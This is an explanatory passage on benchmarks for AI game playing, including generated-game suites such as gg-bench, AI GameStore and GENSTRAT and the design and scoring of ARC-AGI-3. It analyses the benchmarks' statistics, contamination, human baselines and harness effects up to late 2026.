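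Another test by Li and colleagues used 360 games built from rules on Wikipedia. They kept only articles that described a game completely enough to program, and removed near-duplicates. A language model wrote a simulator from each description and repaired it if it failed to compile. For each held-out or Wikipedia game, a model also wrote five sets of game-specific knowledge. All 16 searchers used the best set, so none had better knowledge than the others. In a final test on 17 games, this knowledge came from trained neural networks instead.

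The table shows how often the new algorithms ranked above five of the 15 rivals, averaged over the five runs. The ranking within each game comes from AlphaRank, which allows for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Rival | Training games (50) | Held-out games (19) | Wikipedia games (360) | Neural-network games (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 61.5% | 59.7% | 59.1% | 54.2% |
| PUCT | 65.2% | 62.2% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
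| Score-Bounded MCTS | 58.7% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 58.9% |
| SA-MCTS-4P | 69.6% | 71.9% | 56.6% | 68.2% |
| Gumbel AlphaZero | 77.7% | 92.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% |

The new algorithms did about as well against UCT and PUCT on held-out games as on the training games, so there is little sign that they were overfitted to the training games. But their lead was moderate. With 19 games, 52.4% is a difference of about one game, and the percentages don't show by how much the better program won. The 360 Wikipedia games are the strongest evidence because they are so numerous, and all five algorithms ranked first there. The results on held-out games were less stable when every searcher had 1,000 simulations per move instead of 50 milliseconds, and one of the five algorithms fell to seventh place out of 16.

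Some of the Wikipedia games may differ from the games people play. Li and colleagues checked their method on 38 games with known simulators and found that the generated versions allowed exactly the same moves. But those were well-known games such as chess and Othello, with public code that the model may have seen in training, so errors are more likely in an obscure card game. Such errors matter little for comparing search algorithms, because a simulator with a mistake still defines a game, and all 16 programs played the same one.

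Li and colleagues also tested their programs against engines built for single games. Above their easiest settings, the engines won nearly every match. At the easiest settings, the new programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, and 32% to 41% in Othello. A better search makes better use of the knowledge already in a program but does not add to it.

### Measuring the model or the system

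In the study by Lehrach and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the simulator for one player and chose the moves for the other. The results therefore compare two ways of using the same model and cannot show whether one model is more general than another.

Another experiment by Lehrach and colleagues shows how much the search contributed. They replaced MCTS with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning inside the generated simulators. In Connect Four, where the simulators were perfect, this player won 92 of 100 games against Gemini when it moved first but only two when it moved second. The system with MCTS had won all 200 games. The simulators represented the rules equally well in both cases, so the difference in score came from how the system chose its moves.

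Scores also depend on the computing budget. MCTS ran 1,000 simulations before each move, while the length of Gemini's reasoning was not fixed, and the comparison did not equalize the computation they used. A better search algorithm can save computation. In a small poker game, Li and colleagues' algorithms were harder to exploit after 50 simulations than PUCT was after 1,000. A score reported without a budget could therefore reflect a better algorithm or a longer search.

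There is a good case for counting tool use as part of a model's general ability. Pell treated a program's wins as evidence about the researcher who had analysed the game. By the same reasoning, when a language model does that analysis instead, the wins are evidence about the model. Turning unfamiliar rules into correct code is a difficult and widely useful skill, and anyone testing what a deployed system can do has no reason to take away its tools.

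But the model did only part of the researcher's job. Lehrach and colleagues decided to use a simulator, specified its functions, designed the tests and supplied the search. Li and colleagues let the model write the search too, but designed the template it filled in. The argument from Pell would be stronger for a model that received only the rules and wrote a simulator without being told to. The same issue arises with the code-writing harnesses people have built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without stated rules.

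The argument against counting tools toward a model's score is that they can hide large differences between models. Any model that writes a perfect simulator of Connect Four gets the same strong search, whether it could plan ten moves ahead by itself or fewer than two. The combined score of model and search also drops sharply when a simulator is hard to write, as in gin rummy. The model's score without search is a better guide to how it would handle problems that no one can simulate.

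Testers can measure both by running the same games in several configurations. Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), a talk by Carter Wendelken, one of Lehrach's co-authors, describes a useful intermediate configuration. In AutoHarness, the model writes code that only checks whether a move is legal. The model then chooses its own moves and tries again whenever the code rejects one. Comparing this player with the model alone would show how much illegal moves worsen its play, and comparing it with the full system would show what the simulator and search add. Lehrach and colleagues did not include such a player in their ten games, so their results don't show how well Gemini can play backgammon when all its moves are legal.

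## Benchmarks that keep producing new games

A published game soon stops being new, because it can enter the training data of later language models and developers can tune their systems to it. Designers can make games by hand and keep them secret, as the makers of ARC-AGI-3 do, but testers still have to show the games to the models, which can leak them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on invented rules of language, reports that ChatGPT seemed to recall part of one rule weeks after the researchers had tried out the rule.

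In their 2025 paper on novel games, Ying and colleagues call novelty "ephemeral" for this reason and propose that a benchmark be a process that keeps generating games. Pell built such a generator for chess-like games in 1992. Language models can now write rules and code for a much wider range of games. Researchers have used them to invent games for gg-bench and, for AI GameStore, to rebuild games that people already play.

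### Requirements for a novel game

Ying and colleagues set three requirements for such a benchmark. Each game should have a new structure, part of which players have to discover. Average people should find the games intuitive and be able to learn them. The collection should be diverse, with some games about space or physics and others about what another player wants or believes. To produce new games, designers can change an existing game's board, number of players, mechanics or objective, or combine two games. Reversed tic-tac-toe, for example, changes only the objective. Language models could do much of this work, with people checking that the results are playable.

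The first two requirements partly conflict. People find a game intuitive partly because it resembles things they already know, and a language model has read about many of the same things. Ying and colleagues would therefore measure how players learn in addition to how they score, for example by counting the attempts a model needs to reach average human performance.

### gg-bench: games invented by a language model

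Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games. They prompted it for games that were easy to code, ended quickly, had no draws, rewarded skill and were not similar to Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe or chess. o1 then wrote a program for each game, and the whole set cost $1,162.

The opponents were agents that learned each game by playing against themselves for a million steps. The researchers saved four copies of each agent during training. In matches, the agents chose each move using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with 100 simulations.

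Verma and colleagues filtered out most of the games, leaving 126. They first removed those whose programs crashed or whose trial matches ran past 100 moves. They then had the four saved copies play each other, six matches per pair, and kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing copy became the benchmark opponent, which was meant to ensure that a better player could beat it. When GPT-4o wrote the games instead of o1, only 10 of 1,000 passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical versions of tic-tac-toe.

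Each language model played 30 matches of every game, with the rules and a list of legal moves in front of it.

| Model | Type | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ordinary | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 32.5% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 36.3% |

The prompt told models to reply with only the number of a move. As in the GDL study, this kept the ordinary models from reasoning before they answered, which probably explains much of the gap. o1 may also have benefited from having written the games, although its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error.

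### Familiar, trivial and lucky games

Several of the examples that Verma and colleagues summarise are old games under new names. Light Out Duel, for example, is Kayles, a puzzle more than a century old. Players take turns switching off one light or two adjacent lights in a row of seven, and whoever switches off the last one wins. The first player can win by switching off the middle light and then mirroring every move, a strategy also used in reversed tic-tac-toe. The same strategy wins Isolation, where players claim squares on a line of 13 and may not claim a square next to one already taken.

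In Reach 27, players add a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 27 wins. The first player can win by adding 7 and then answering every $n$ with $10-n$, which brings the total to 17 and then 27. Reach 27 is closely related to Nim, which the prompt had excluded.

Other games offer no real choice. In Power Match, each player picks a base and an exponent from 1 to 9, and the higher power wins. Both players should always pick $9^9$, and the second player then wins every round because ties go to them. In Divide and Conquer, players take turns dividing a shared number by one of its prime factors, and whoever reaches 1 wins. But the starting number determines how many turns the game takes. For example, $60 = 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 5$ always takes four turns, so the second player always wins.

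The 80% filter should have removed Divide and Conquer, because no player can be better at it than another. But six matches are too few to tell skill from luck. If coin tosses decided a game, one of two players would win at least five of six matches 22% of the time. Four saved copies make six pairs, so at least one pair would have a result that lopsided 77% of the time. But games of pure luck can't be very common in gg-bench, because every model would win about half of its matches in them. Llama won 7.4% of its matches overall, so these games make up at most about 15% of the set.

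The programs may also contain errors. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games by hand and found that all ten followed their rulebooks, but with a sample that small, up to a quarter of the set could still have errors. The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20% to 37% of the total and combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because combat is harder to code correctly.

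The opponents are a further weakness. Each is a copy that had lost to another, and nobody knows how far it falls short of perfect play. The shortfall surely varies from game to game, so a win rate of 36% is hard to interpret. Verma and colleagues suggest switching to stronger copies, or letting models play each other, once scores get too high. For the smallest games, it would be better to have a computer work out the best move at each point and check whether the model finds it. Reach 27, for example, has only 27 running totals before the end. The same calculation would identify games like Divide and Conquer, in which every move leads to the same result.

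Newer models also write many unusable games. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of games whose creators kept 474 of the more than 2,000 candidates that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 produced under detailed constraints.

### AI GameStore: versions of games that people play

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) base their test on games that people have designed for other people. They argue that play prepares people for life's challenges, and that people invent and pass on games that exercise the abilities they need. On this view, the set of all games that people could make and enjoy, the "Multiverse of Human Games", would draw on nearly every human ability. A machine that could learn any of these games as well as a person with the same amount of practice would have something like human general intelligence. Sampling from all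 computable games would be a worse test, because nobody would want to play most of them.

The argument's weak point is the link it draws between what people enjoy and what they need. Slot machines are popular too, and many useful abilities, such as keeping careful records for years, make poor games. Even if the argument holds for all possible human games, it holds less well for those at the top of app store charts.

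The researchers collected about 8,000 chart entries from the Apple App Store in 15 countries and from the PC games store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select games that a player could sample in a few minutes without specialist knowledge and that would work as a small browser program with a numerical score. This left 100 games.

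Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Every version had to use only the keyboard, keep score, have several levels and allow pauses. After automated tests, one of the researchers played the game and told the model what to fix. This process took about five rounds and half an hour per game.

For the human baseline, 106 people each played ten of the games once, for two minutes per game. Seven models played every game three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after each second while the model chose its key presses for the next second, in five short segments. The models could also keep notes. Two minutes of play typically took a model at least 20 minutes.

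### What a score of 8% means

Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100 and converted each model's score to

$$\text{normalised score} = \text{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{model's score}}{\text{human median}},\; 1,\; 10000\right)$$

where "clip" raises anything below 1 to 1 and lowers anything above 10,000 to 10,000. They then took the geometric mean over all 100 games. GPT-5.2 scored 8.3, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.5, with no significant differences among the top six models.

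These figures do not describe a typical game. The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human level in the others. A model that scores 0 in four games out of ten and 25 in the other six has an ordinary average of 15, but its geometric mean is 6.9 when each 0 is raised to the minimum score of 1. With a minimum of 0.1, the geometric mean would be 2.7. The headline number therefore depends heavily on the minimum score given to complete failures.

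To find out which abilities were lacking, three of the researchers rated how much each game required each of seven abilities. The table groups 98 of the games by the ability they required most. "World-model learning" means working out rules that the game's description leaves out.

| Strongest demand | Games | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and movement | 38 | 8.3 |
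| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Several demands equally | 29 | 4.7 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

Ying and colleagues name memory, planning and world-model learning as the main weaknesses. The evidence is thin, because few of the games test these abilities. Memory was not the strongest demand in any game, and its average rating was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Games that need memory also tend to need other abilities, so a model may fail them for other reasons. The individual failures are easier to interpret. In a puzzle about sorting coloured water, GPT-5.2 kept attempting the same forbidden pour, a mistake that people soon stopped making. In a version of Angry Birds, it often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the target.

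The models did no better in games with little time pressure, so slow reactions don't explain the low scores. The harness may explain some of the gap. On the ten public games, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 inside the coding tool Claude Code, while Opus 4.5 scored 5.9 in the standard harness. The model and the harness both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The other 90 games remain private, so models are unlikely to have seen their exact levels or code, but they may still know the rules. In a test of the public games, 25 people rated the mechanics of the new versions 86 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. A faithful copy of Angry Birds may be a fair sample of human games, but it isn't new to a model that has read about Angry Birds, or to a person who has played it. As a trial, two students invented new mechanics for 30 of the games. In one, a cat that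 used to stay on its platform can chase the player's mouse anywhere but sees only what is in its line of sight. These variants are closer to what the 2025 proposal described, but the researchers did not test the models on them.

### Measuring how new a game is

Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in another form, because when the numbers are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, the winning sets are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. Under a good measure of novelty, this game would have to count as old and reversed tic-tac-toe as at least partly new.

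Most existing checks compare surface features. Verma and colleagues ran plagiarism software on their game programs and found little overlap, but they compared the programs only with each other, so the test could not have detected Kayles. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* describes a search for fragments of its rules in several large collections of training text, which can find copied wording but not a reworded rule. For *OmniGameArena* (2026), a set of 12 purpose-built video games, the designers showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and explain how it worked. The model recognised many games from older benchmarks but had much more trouble with the new ones. However, a familiar game with new artwork could also pass this test.

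*Measuring Board Game Distance* (Stephenson, 2023) compares the structure of games in the Ludii system by calculating distances between them from a list of general concepts. According to *General Board Game Concepts* (2021), the software reads some concepts from the rules, such as the size of the board, and gets others by playing thousands of random games. Concepts about boards and lines would place the number game far from tic-tac-toe, but statistics from random play, such as the average length of a game, would be identical for the two games. Reversed tic-tac-toe would be close to the original on nearly every concept, even though good play is very different. Stephenson compares two ways of calculating the distance, gets different results and calls such measures subjective.

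Novelty also depends on what the player expects. The prior probability $P(\Omega)$ in the 2025 Bayesian account by Ying and colleagues suggests measuring a game's novelty by how surprising its true rules are:

$$\text{novelty} = -\log_2 P(\Omega)$$

For a newcomer who is 95% sure that a line wins, ordinary tic-tac-toe has a novelty of 0.07 bits, and the reversed game, where a line loses, has 4.3 bits. A tester could approximate this for a language model by asking it to predict, before each move, what will happen. But surprising rules can still be easy to exploit once the player knows them. A more direct test would measure how much practice on known games helps a player in the new one. The less it helps, the newer the game is. This test is easy to run with small agents trained from scratch, but no one can remove all the games from a large language model's training data.

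### Results for models of late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken those tested in the gg-bench and GameStore papers. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these newer models on generated card games with betting. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, assembles the rules from a random seed. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and may risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card. The highest total wins, with three extra points for a pair of jacks and three points off for each king. The generator rejects games that one seat wins too often under random play, or in which some rules almost never apply. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 seeds, and the researchers chose 50 varied games from these.

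Random play alone would not expose every trivial game. Power Match, for example, looks nearly even when both players choose at random, and its flaw appears only when they play well. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore also calculated perfect play for 27 games. The best models already matched a perfect player's results in these games, so the games can no longer show which of those models is better.

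Over the 50 games, GPT-6 Astra came first of 12 models with an advantage of 0.72 chips per game, but its margin of error overlaps with those of the next three, including the older GPT-5.4 at 0.64. Claude Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied at 0.45. Llama 3.3 came last at −2.56. On the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 to 5.6 chips, partly because the stakes were higher. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that new games rule out memorised solutions but not general knowledge of strategy, which they want to measure. That knowledge may be mostly about poker, since every game in the set involves cards and bets.

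*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead hides the rules of its 20 hand-designed text games, and some games have rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players had five attempts at each game, except the five hardest, where they had ten. The table shows the average score over all attempts and the best score from a single attempt, both averaged across the games on a common scale. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are coding tools that served as harnesses.

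| Player | Best attempt | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Top five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |

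Li and colleagues emphasise that the best human score is higher than any model's. That score combines the top result from 21 to 30 students in each game, so no one person achieved it. Over all attempts, the strongest models did better than the students, so a typical student would probably have lost to them. The harness mattered about as much as the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17 points by moving from OpenCode to Codex.

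Each of the 20 games can produce new versions with different characters or layouts, so the benchmark can test whether a model has learned the rule or only the answer. When the version changed between attempts but the rule stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, some weaker agents kept picking the same menu position after the menu had changed.

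## ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated rules or goal

In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson foresaw two steps beyond games with written rules: inductive game playing, where players learn the rules from example matches, and "really general game playing", where players have only sensors, actions and a meter of their success. They thought researchers were unlikely to take up the really general form soon, although a few students had tried it. A benchmark for the inductive form appeared in 2019. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, comes close to the really general form.

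### Learning rules from records of play

In *Inductive general game playing*, Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) took 50 games from the Stanford competition, including checkers, Sudoku and Sokoban. They generated records of play from the GDL rules and tested whether programs could recover the rules from those records. Each game has four separate tasks: learning which moves are legal, what the next state is, when play ends and what each player scores.

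In rock-paper-scissors, an example might show that one player chose stone, the other chose paper, and neither had any points yet. The program is also given statements that are true of the next state (the player who chose paper has 1 point) and statements that are false (that player has 0 points, or 2). It has to find rules that produce all the true statements and none of the false ones. The program is given the fact that paper beats stone, but it has to invent the concept of winning a round. Connect Four requires the concept of a line. The original rules for scoring Connect Four use helper concepts like this and contain 72 elementary statements, but would need more than 400 without them.

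Cropper and colleagues tested several inductive logic programming systems, which learn logical rules from examples. The table shows the two best and two simpler methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Tasks solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP | 86% | 40% |
| Metagol | 69% | 34% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80% | 19% |
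| Accepting every statement | 48% | 4% |

The nearest-neighbour method looks up the five most similar examples and copies their answer, without learning any rules. It beat Metagol on balanced accuracy, although it solved far fewer tasks perfectly. Balanced accuracy, like the Jaccard index in the GDL experiments with language models, gives a lot of credit to programs that haven't learned the rules. Even ILASP's 40% overstates how many games it could have played, because playing a game requires solving all four of its tasks.

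The programs also could not choose what they observed or try a move to test a guess. A player of reversed tic-tac-toe can do this by completing a line on purpose. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) extends this kind of task to language models and arcade games. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to gather their own evidence by trying actions.

### What the player sees and can do

ARC Prize describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short series of such grids when something on the screen moves by itself. Nothing changes while the player thinks. Each game uses some of seven actions. In ARC Prize's documentation, four correspond to up, down, left and right, though their effects vary by game. The others are a key with no fixed meaning, an undo key and a click on any cell. The player can also restart the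 level.

The player knows which actions are available but not what they do. The instructions for language models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" but do not explain what winning involves. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, point out that the only feedback comes when the player completes a level. This is less help than the running meter Genesereth and Björnsson imagined. In a game that uses clicks, the player also has 4,096 cells to try.

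The designers could assume only core knowledge, a psychologists' term for basic ideas that people have without schooling. ARC Prize lists four kinds: the idea that objects persist and can collide, simple geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, intuitive physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and do not use conventions such as green for "go". But they use some video game conventions. Rudakov and colleagues describe, for instance, a status bar that counts down the remaining steps. Someone who has played video games will probably recognise it at once, and a language model trained on text about such games may too.

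Every game also had to be new. As a practical test, ARC Prize asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Taken literally, this test flags very few pairs of games. If the shortest program for each game has 200 lines, a program that solves both must also have at least 200, so it can be 50% shorter only if it solves the second game without a single extra line. In practice, nobody finds the shortest programs, so the test may have flagged more pairs, but it can't have been a sensitive measure of novelty.

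The designers had firmer evidence that players could not win by chance. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that random search solved a few of the games ARC Prize released that year. For the full benchmark, ARC Prize required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on first levels, which serve as tutorials.

### A first game of ls20

The public game ls20 has only a code for a name, because a descriptive title might give away the goal. A new player sees a map with walls, a few coloured shapes and the status bar. The player has four actions. Pressing one moves a small object, so the player learns what they control. It also uses up one of the steps in the bar. When the bar runs out, the level starts again.

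In one level, walking over a certain object changes the shape of a symbol elsewhere on the screen. The player has to notice the change, work out what caused it, and discover that the exit opens only when the symbol has the right shape. Researchers call the symbol a key and the exit a door, but nothing on the screen looks like either. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) puts the human baseline for this level at about ten actions. Random play solves it once in 355 attempts.

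In the second level, some objects refill the bar, so the best route may include a detour. In the third, the symbol must also have the right colour. In the preview version, the eighth and last level showed only part of the map. A player who understood the exit in the first level needs to learn only what has changed, while one who got through by luck still has to work out the basic rule in a more complicated level. All the games follow this plan, with at least six levels each, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones rather than just getting bigger.

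The game is deterministic, so the same actions from the same position always have the same result. A player can therefore restart a level and repeat a route that worked, but a restart counts as an action, according to the agents' instructions in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026).

### Public and private games

The benchmark has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, with 183 levels in all, as a demonstration. It uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries some risk of a leak. It uses the remaining 55 "fully private" games in a competition where programs run without internet access.

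The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less than it did in earlier ARC benchmarks, where ARC Prize found signs of contamination. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt presented the tasks as grids of numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, but the model's reasoning still matched the numbers to the colours that ARC uses. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also suspects that models had effectively practised on large numbers of similar tasks, which hiding the test set does not prevent if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones.

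### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize took the idea of counting actions partly from Tsividis and colleagues, who had compared EMPA with people in a similar way. For level $l$ of a game, let $r_l$ be the human baseline divided by the number of actions the agent took. The paper defines the level score as

$$S_l = \bigl(\min(1.15,\ r_l)\bigr)^2$$

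with a score of 0 for a level the agent did not complete. As printed, this applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. But ARC Prize states in the same paper that a level can score at most 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* has the same limit. The intended formula must therefore be

$$S_l = \min(1.15,\ r_l^2)$$

Each level's weight is its number, so the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with $n$ levels, the weights add up to $W = 1 + 2 + \cdots + n$. If the agent completes the first $k$ levels of game $e$, the game score is

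$$E_e = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + k}{W},\ \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + \cdots + kS_k}{W}\right)$$

The first fraction sets an upper limit on the score, and the second is the weighted average of the level scores. The total score is the plain average over all games in the set $D$:

$$T = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{e \in D} E_e$$

Here is an agent's result in an imaginary game with three levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
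|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |

The game score is $(1 \times 1.15 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.64)/6$, or 59.5%. Without the squaring, the agent's 40 actions on level 2 would have earned half credit instead of a quarter. ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from play that completes levels by trying everything.

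The limit on the game score matters for an agent that plays the early levels well and then gets stuck. If this agent had earned 1.15 on each of the first two levels and never finished the third, its weighted average would be 57.5%. The limit reduces this to 50%, the combined weight of the levels it completed.

Scoring counts only actions taken in the game. An agent can reason for hours, run code or search through its own simulator between moves without losing any points. Actions spent on exploration, such as testing what a button does, count for both the agent and the people who set the baseline.

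To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes that many actions scores at most 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so stopping the agent also keeps it from playing any later levels. In the example, an agent that needed 101 actions for level 2 would never reach level 3, which is worth half the game's score.

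### The human study

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 to take part, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that nobody mentioned AI testing to them. Chollet, posting as Francois on Hacker News, wrote that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed. The testers were therefore neither an elite group nor a random sample of humanity.

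According to the paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games (ARC Prize's article on the data gives 458 participants). About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt per game, with no instructions, and could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level; otherwise it went back to its designer.

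The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four or five people finish.

The median leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is based on fewer and better players as a game goes on. The ninth and last level of the public game bp35 accounts for a fifth of the game's weight, but only two of the 14 people who tried the game completed that level, so its baseline is the slower of their two results.

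### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%." This means that at least two people completed every game, and that a player who matched the baseline on every level would score 100% by definition. The figure is not an average of human scores.

The typical participant did much worse. In the public games, which are the easier ones, people completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80. In ls20, six of 13 people completed all seven levels, two completed five, one completed two, and four completed at most one. Even if all 13 had played efficiently enough to lose points only for unfinished levels, their average score would have been at most 56%.

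These completion rates may understate what people can do, since half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. With only $5 at stake and other games to play, it made sense for participants to move on. However, ARC Prize did not count attempts of 30 actions or fewer, and it excluded people who rushed through games without much effort. Both choices probably raised the rates.

The two-person rule lets in some games that most people can't solve. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes the same point about ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark. The average person scored 66% on it, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. If one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. A game that fails can also be revised and retested. Two successes are still good evidence that an untrained person can solve the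 game, because random play would almost never get through all its levels.

*momom2's Shortform* calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. It says the score is close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches the best human. That is an overstatement, since an agent that needs 20% more actions than the median finisher on every level still scores 69%. But the score can't measure how far an agent exceeds human play, because no game can score above 100%.

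### How the baseline changes the score

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid outliers. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median result and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. In at least one level, an early choice that looked harmless could put the shortest route out of reach, so a baseline near the best result partly measured luck. The higher cap lets a player make up for one slow level by beating the baseline on others.

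If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 36, 50 and 80 actions, the old baseline is 24 and the new one is 36.

| Actions taken | Score with the old baseline | Score with the new baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 44% | 100% |
| 48 | 25% | 56% |
| 160 | 2% | 5% |

The median finisher would have scored 44% under the scoring rule that applied when ARC Prize announced that humans score 100%. ARC Prize said the net effect of its changes was half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. That is plausible for the AI systems of the time, which scored below 1%, but not for players near the human level. Below the caps, the new baseline multiplies every score in this example by 2.25, which adds few points to a very low score and many to a high one.

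## How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 100% in 2026

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. By 18 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. The models improved greatly, but part of the rise came from a change in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries over only the model's visible replies from one move to the next. The provider adapter, which ARC Prize introduced in September, also carries over the model's private reasoning.

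| Date | System | Public games, standard harness | Semi-private games, standard harness | Semi-private games, provider adapter | Competition games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | StochasticGoose | – | – | – | 12.58% |
| Mar 2026 | Best model at launch | – | 0.51% | – | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0.18% | – | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% | – | – |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.5% | – | – |
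| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% | – | – |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 30.2% | – | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 70.3% | 100% | – |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 49.8% | 97.5% | – |
| Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 81.2% | – | – |
| Dec 2026 | Tufa Labs | – | – | – | 72.56% |

The launch figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports only that the scores were below 1%. Early scores can differ between sources because ARC Prize changed its scoring rules after the launch. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported the 100%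 score.

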